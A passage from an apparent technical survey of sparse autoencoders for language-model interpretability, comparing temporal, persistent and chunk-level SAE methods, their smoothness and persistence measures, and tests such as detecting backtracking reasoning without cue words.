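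Features in video SAEs flicker in the same way, and in video it is easier to see that the content has hardly changed. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a feature for a hand pushing an object may be active in one frame, inactive in the next and active again two frames later.

### Separating what earlier tokens predict

The remedy in *Priors in Time*, called Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a new part:

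$$x_t \approx D z^{p}_t + D z^{n}_t$$

Both parts use the same dictionary $D$. An attention layer computes the predictable scores $z^p_t$ as a weighted average over earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE encoder computes the new scores $z^n_t$ from the remainder. Only the new scores have to be sparse. Suppose earlier activations in a passage about finance have a 4 in their first entry, which represents finance, and the activation at "bank" is (4, 3). The predictable part can supply (4, 0) and leave (0, 3) for the sparse features. The lookup table in tokenized SAEs instead supplies what the current token would contribute without context.

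On web text, this method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but alone explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the new part. The new part therefore contains most of what distinguishes one activation from another.

To see which kind of information each part contains, the researchers divided the variation in the activations along a text into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy. They then measured how closely each set of scores matched the two halves, where 1 would be a perfect match:

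| Scores | Match with slow half | Match with fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard SAEs favour fast variation, as the complaint would suggest, but they don't miss the slow variation entirely.

The predictable part is smooth largely by construction, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their earlier tokens and averages over those tokens tend to be similar. This makes some of the tests hard to interpret. In 50 generated stories with clear events, the predictable scores were much more similar within an event than across events, but tokens in the same event are also closer together, which could itself make their scores more similar.

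Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The predictable scores for the subject and the verb were about as similar as in clear sentences such as "The sailors man the boat", whereas with standard SAEs the similarity differed between the two kinds of sentence. *Priors in Time* interprets this as evidence that the predictable part reflects the correct reading. But the predictable scores come from earlier tokens and contain little about the word "man" itself, so they might stay the same even if the model misread the sentence.

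The most informative test used a 500-word text generated by a random walk around a small network of words. The network was new to the model, but after enough steps the model predicted neighbours of the current word. A plot of the predictable scores showed the network's shape clearly, while plots of the other scores showed it only partly. The plot alone is weak evidence, because averaging recent words in a random walk would also place neighbours close together. However, replacing the final token's representation with that of another word changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words. This did not work with any of the other scores, so the predictable part seems to contain something the model uses.

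The name "predictable" is only partly accurate, because the attention layer uses the current activation to choose which earlier tokens to average, so it doesn't predict that activation from the past alone. The layer is also large. Luo and colleagues put it at about a billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

The split also doesn't suit every layer. About four-fifths of the way through a Llama model, the new part came to explain most of the activation during training. *Priors in Time* suggests that late layers may discard context they no longer need. If so, ordinary SAEs could have the right assumptions for those layers, and sharp activation there would partly be a property of the model.

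### Rewarding similarity between neighbours

Bhalla and colleagues made a smaller change in their Temporal SAEs. They assigned 20% of the features to a high-level group and 80% to a low-level group. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the low-level group adds whatever is missing.

They also added a contrastive loss that applies only to the high-level group. Each training example is a pair of adjacent tokens from one text. If $z_t^{(i)}$ stands for the high-level scores at token $t$ of text $i$, the loss for that text is

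$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

where $j$ runs over all the texts in the batch. A second term does the same with the two tokens' roles swapped. The loss is low when a token's scores resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. With two texts in a batch, a similarity of 0.9 to the neighbour and 0.1 to the other text gives a loss of 0.37. If the high-level features had the same scores everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69, so the SAE can't succeed by keeping its features constant.

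Temporal SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, they explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% for Matryoshka and 76% for BatchTopK. In Pythia-160M, the figures were 94%, 95% and 95%, in the same order. First-letter absorption was about as common in Temporal SAEs as in Matryoshka SAEs.

Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the features to predict the part of speech of tokens from exam questions, which question each token came from, and the question's subject. Temporal SAEs did considerably better than both baselines on the subject and the question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The pattern was the same on two other text collections and in both models.

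Recognizing which question a token came from is close to what the contrastive loss rewards directly. But the loss pushes apart the scores of two medical questions, because they are different texts. The better results on recognizing subjects are therefore more convincing evidence that the features capture meaning than the results on recognizing questions.

Variations on the training for Pythia-160M support the distinction. The table gives the change in accuracy, compared with the normal Temporal SAE, for probes that used five features:

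| Change in training | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token instead of the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put half of the features in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Penalize differences between neighbours, without comparing texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Comparing more distant tokens made the features much better at identifying the question but no better at identifying the subject. A feature can evidently follow a particular text without representing the text's subject.

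### Four ways to measure smoothness and persistence

Bhalla and colleagues' main measure of smoothness takes each feature that is active in a text and finds the largest change in its score between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation:

$$\max_t \frac{|f_i(x_t) - f_i(x_{t-1})|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|}$$

The smoothness measure is averaged over features and texts, and lower values count as smoother. It is poorly suited to showing whether features have gaps. If the model's activation changes by the same amount at every step, the feature traces 0, 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0, 5, 0, 5, 0 get the same value, because the largest change is 5 in both. A feature that activates weakly also counts as smoother than one that activates strongly, even if their traces have the same shape.

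Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs on the same layers and applied the same measure:

| Model | Study | All features | High-level group | Low-level group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

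The Gemma results agree, but the order of the groups is reversed on Pythia. Even in Bhalla and colleagues' own results, the Temporal SAE as a whole is hardly smoother than a BatchTopK SAE, which has a value of 0.13 for both models. The loss seems to have mostly sorted smooth and rough features into separate groups.

Other measures use the whole trace. One compares the power of its fast and slow frequencies. Another, based on wavelets, repeatedly averages neighbouring scores and adds up the differences that the averaging removes. The wavelet measure is 3.9 for the high-level group and 14.0 for the low-level group, which separates them much more clearly. But it is 8.3 for all the features together, between Matryoshka (8.1) and BatchTopK (9.0).

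Luo and colleagues' measure of persistence avoids the problem of gaps by following the activation itself. If $p_t$ is the activation's projection onto a feature's decoder vector, the persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{t+\tau} \mid \text{active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}{\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}$$

Suppose the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 9 where the feature is active and 3 ten tokens later. Then $R(10)$ is $(3-1)/(9-1)$, so a quarter of the rise remains. For ordinary SAEs, Luo and colleagues fitted curves in which persistence after $\tau$ tokens falls as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural text and roughly as $\tau^{-0.9}$ in text stitched together from different documents. On those curves, persistence after 64 tokens would be about 26% of its value after one token in natural text, but only about 2% in stitched text.

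The width of a spike in an ordinary SAE's trace therefore depends partly on the SAE. The same measure did not clearly separate the two groups in the Temporal SAEs.

### Tests that a smoothness loss doesn't target

A loss that rewards smooth features will produce them whether or not the model represents anything smoothly. Taking a running average of any feature's scores would also make them smooth, even for a feature that detects the word "the". Smoothness mainly shows that the training worked, so the case for the new dictionaries has to rest on other tests.

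Bhalla and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 2B with 30 features. High-level features changed the subject of the generated text while keeping it coherent over a wide range of steering strengths, whereas Matryoshka features often made the model repeat tokens at high strengths. However, steering raises a feature at every token, which suits features that training has encouraged to stay on.

In Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAEs, each feature $j$ has a state that carries over from token to token. The new state is a weighted average of the previous state, with weight $\lambda_j$, and the feature's sparse score at the current token, with weight $1-\lambda_j$. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, a score of 10 followed by zeros gives a state of 1.0, then 0.9, then 0.81. Training adjusts $\lambda_j$ only to improve reconstruction, with no loss for smoothness, so it could bring $\lambda_j$ close to zero if persistence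 didn't help. Most features became fast, with a low $\lambda_j$, but a small number became slow. This suggests that many signals in the model are local, but some are useful to carry forward.

In a text assembled from exam questions on different subjects, the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. This is probably partly because the slow states automatically pool evidence over many tokens.

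Slow features were more active than fast features on punctuation and conjunctions, and less active on nouns. Tigges and colleagues had already found that models store sentiment at commas. Some of the seemingly random positions where a topic feature activates may therefore be tokens where the model collects information about the preceding text. This may help explain why a feature for legal text activates on tokens that aren't legal vocabulary.

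### Averaging over a passage

*Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026) trains its chunk-level SAEs on runs of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens instead of individual tokens. Each chunk's activation is the average of its tokens' activations. For example, two tokens with the activations (6, 2) and (4, −2) average to (5, 0). The first entry stays large because it is positive in both tokens, while the second entries cancel out.

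Several versions, each with 65,536 features, were trained on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average it receives. The Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately, so attention cannot carry information between them. A subject shared by both chunks helps with this prediction, while wording found in only one is of little use. A third version, Joint-Chunk, both reconstructs the average it receives and predicts the neighbouring chunk's average.

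Neighbouring chunks are far from independent. A conventional network without a sparsity constraint could predict about 68% of the variance in one chunk's average from its neighbour's average.

A language model examined ten texts that strongly activated each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. A feature counted as high-level if one concept or function explained at least six of the texts and no simple rule about words or formatting could explain them. The share of high-level features was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for BatchTopK. It seems to have been 16.8% for the Temporal SAE, so rewarding smoothness between neighbouring tokens didn't make high-level features more common than in BatchTopK.

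Averaging makes it harder for a feature to depend on one word, so some increase was to be expected. Perhaps more surprisingly, about two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed. An average can preserve vocabulary and formatting that recur throughout a passage.

A retrieval test used the scores for one chunk to look for another chunk from the same document among 749 candidates. The two chunks had a word overlap of at most 10%. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best of the token-level methods. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

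This result is impressive for document search, but Cross-Chunk was trained on almost the same task. Mean-Chunk was not, and it also beat the token-level SAEs, although by less. Cross-Chunk's advantage was smaller in classifying scientific papers by field, which is less similar to its training objective. With Cross-Chunk, 70.6% of each paper's ten nearest neighbours were from the same field, compared with 67.8% for the Temporal SAE and 66.7% for BatchTopK. The figure for Mean-Chunk was 66.6%, so averaging alone didn't help here.

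### Backtracking without "wait"

The best test of whether passage features respond to more than particular words used five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each kind, the researchers used generated passages to choose one feature per SAE, then set a threshold that at most 5% of unrelated documents exceeded. They tested the feature on 100 new passages and two rewritten versions of each. The cue-free version kept the reasoning but removed words such as "wait". The cue-only version kept such words in a passage without the reasoning. Ma and colleagues similarly inserted tokens into ordinary text.

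Mean-Chunk is the SAE mentioned earlier that detected 66% of cue-free backtracking. The token-level SAEs detected under 5%, which is no better than the rate at which they were allowed to fire on unrelated documents. On the original passages, however, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall across the five kinds of reasoning, so its features were good detectors when the familiar words were present.

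Mean-Chunk also generally stayed below its threshold on the cue-only passages, so it wasn't simply detecting everything. The token-level SAEs did worse. The overall score is the average of the detection rate on cue-free passages and the rejection rate on cue-only ones:

| SAE | Average over the five kinds of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | 25.9% |
| BatchTopK | 46.6% |
| Joint-Chunk, three further settings | 59.2% to 64.0% |

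A detector that never fired would score 50%, since it would miss every cue-free passage and correctly reject every cue-only one. Both token-level SAEs score below 50%, and Joint-Chunk scores only moderately above it. The Temporal SAE's score implies that it fired on at least 48% of the cue-only passages, even if it detected none of the cue-free ones.

The comparison is biased against the token-level SAEs in one respect. The rewritten passages remove or keep words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, but nobody identified and removed the phrases that most activate the Mean-Chunk feature. *Beyond Token Scale* defends this choice by saying that the aim is to find reasoning that lacks the usual cues. That is reasonable for a search tool, but a test of what each feature represents would remove every feature's own cues.

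The results also depend on how token scores are combined into a document score. A token-level feature counted as active if its score exceeded the threshold at even one token, which gives it many chances to fire by mistake. When the researchers averaged BatchTopK's scores over 128-token chunks and reset the threshold, its rejection rate for cue-only backtracking passages rose by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate for the original passages fell by 31 points. Averaging the scores after training made the feature more selective but not a better detector of backtracking. This supports the view that training on averages changes what the features represent.

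### What an average leaves out

A chunk-level feature has one score for the whole passage, so it has no token-by-token trace. A reader can't tell from the score where in the passage a plan was abandoned, or whether the evidence was in one word or spread over fifty. Averaging can also hide brief events. A direction that scores 9 at one token and zero elsewhere contributes 0.28 to the average over 32 tokens and less than 0.02 to the average over 512. A direction that scores only 1 at every token contributes 1 in both cases.

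Der and colleagues measured how much detail SAEs lose when trained on activations averaged over a conversation turn. They divided the squared reconstruction error by the squared length of the original activation, so an SAE that always returned zero would have an error of 1. On individual tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had an error of 1.799, worse than returning zero, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE.

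In another test, a language model read descriptions of a turn's active features and tried to pick the right text out of ten. It succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with ordinary features ranked by their highest score. Ordinary features are better at this because distinctive words identify a text. In a comparison of which list of features described a turn's subject, style and purpose more completely, the turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its matchups with other lists.

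An SAE can learn from the average without discarding the tokens. Der and colleagues trained a nested SAE that uses half of its features to reconstruct the average and all of them to reconstruct each token. Its error on averages was 0.116, compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE. Its error on tokens was 0.167, nearly as low as the ordinary SAE's. But its descriptions were less complete and won only 31.5% of their comparisons, so good reconstruction at both scales didn't preserve the main benefit of averaging.

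One could recover a token-by-token trace from a chunk-level SAE by projecting each token's activation onto a feature's decoder vector, without a threshold. If the projection onto Mean-Chunk's backtracking direction rose only where a plan changes, the model would represent backtracking as a local event that ordinary SAEs fail to isolate. If it stayed high for the rest of the passage, the model would be representing a lasting state that the sharp traces of token-level features don't show.
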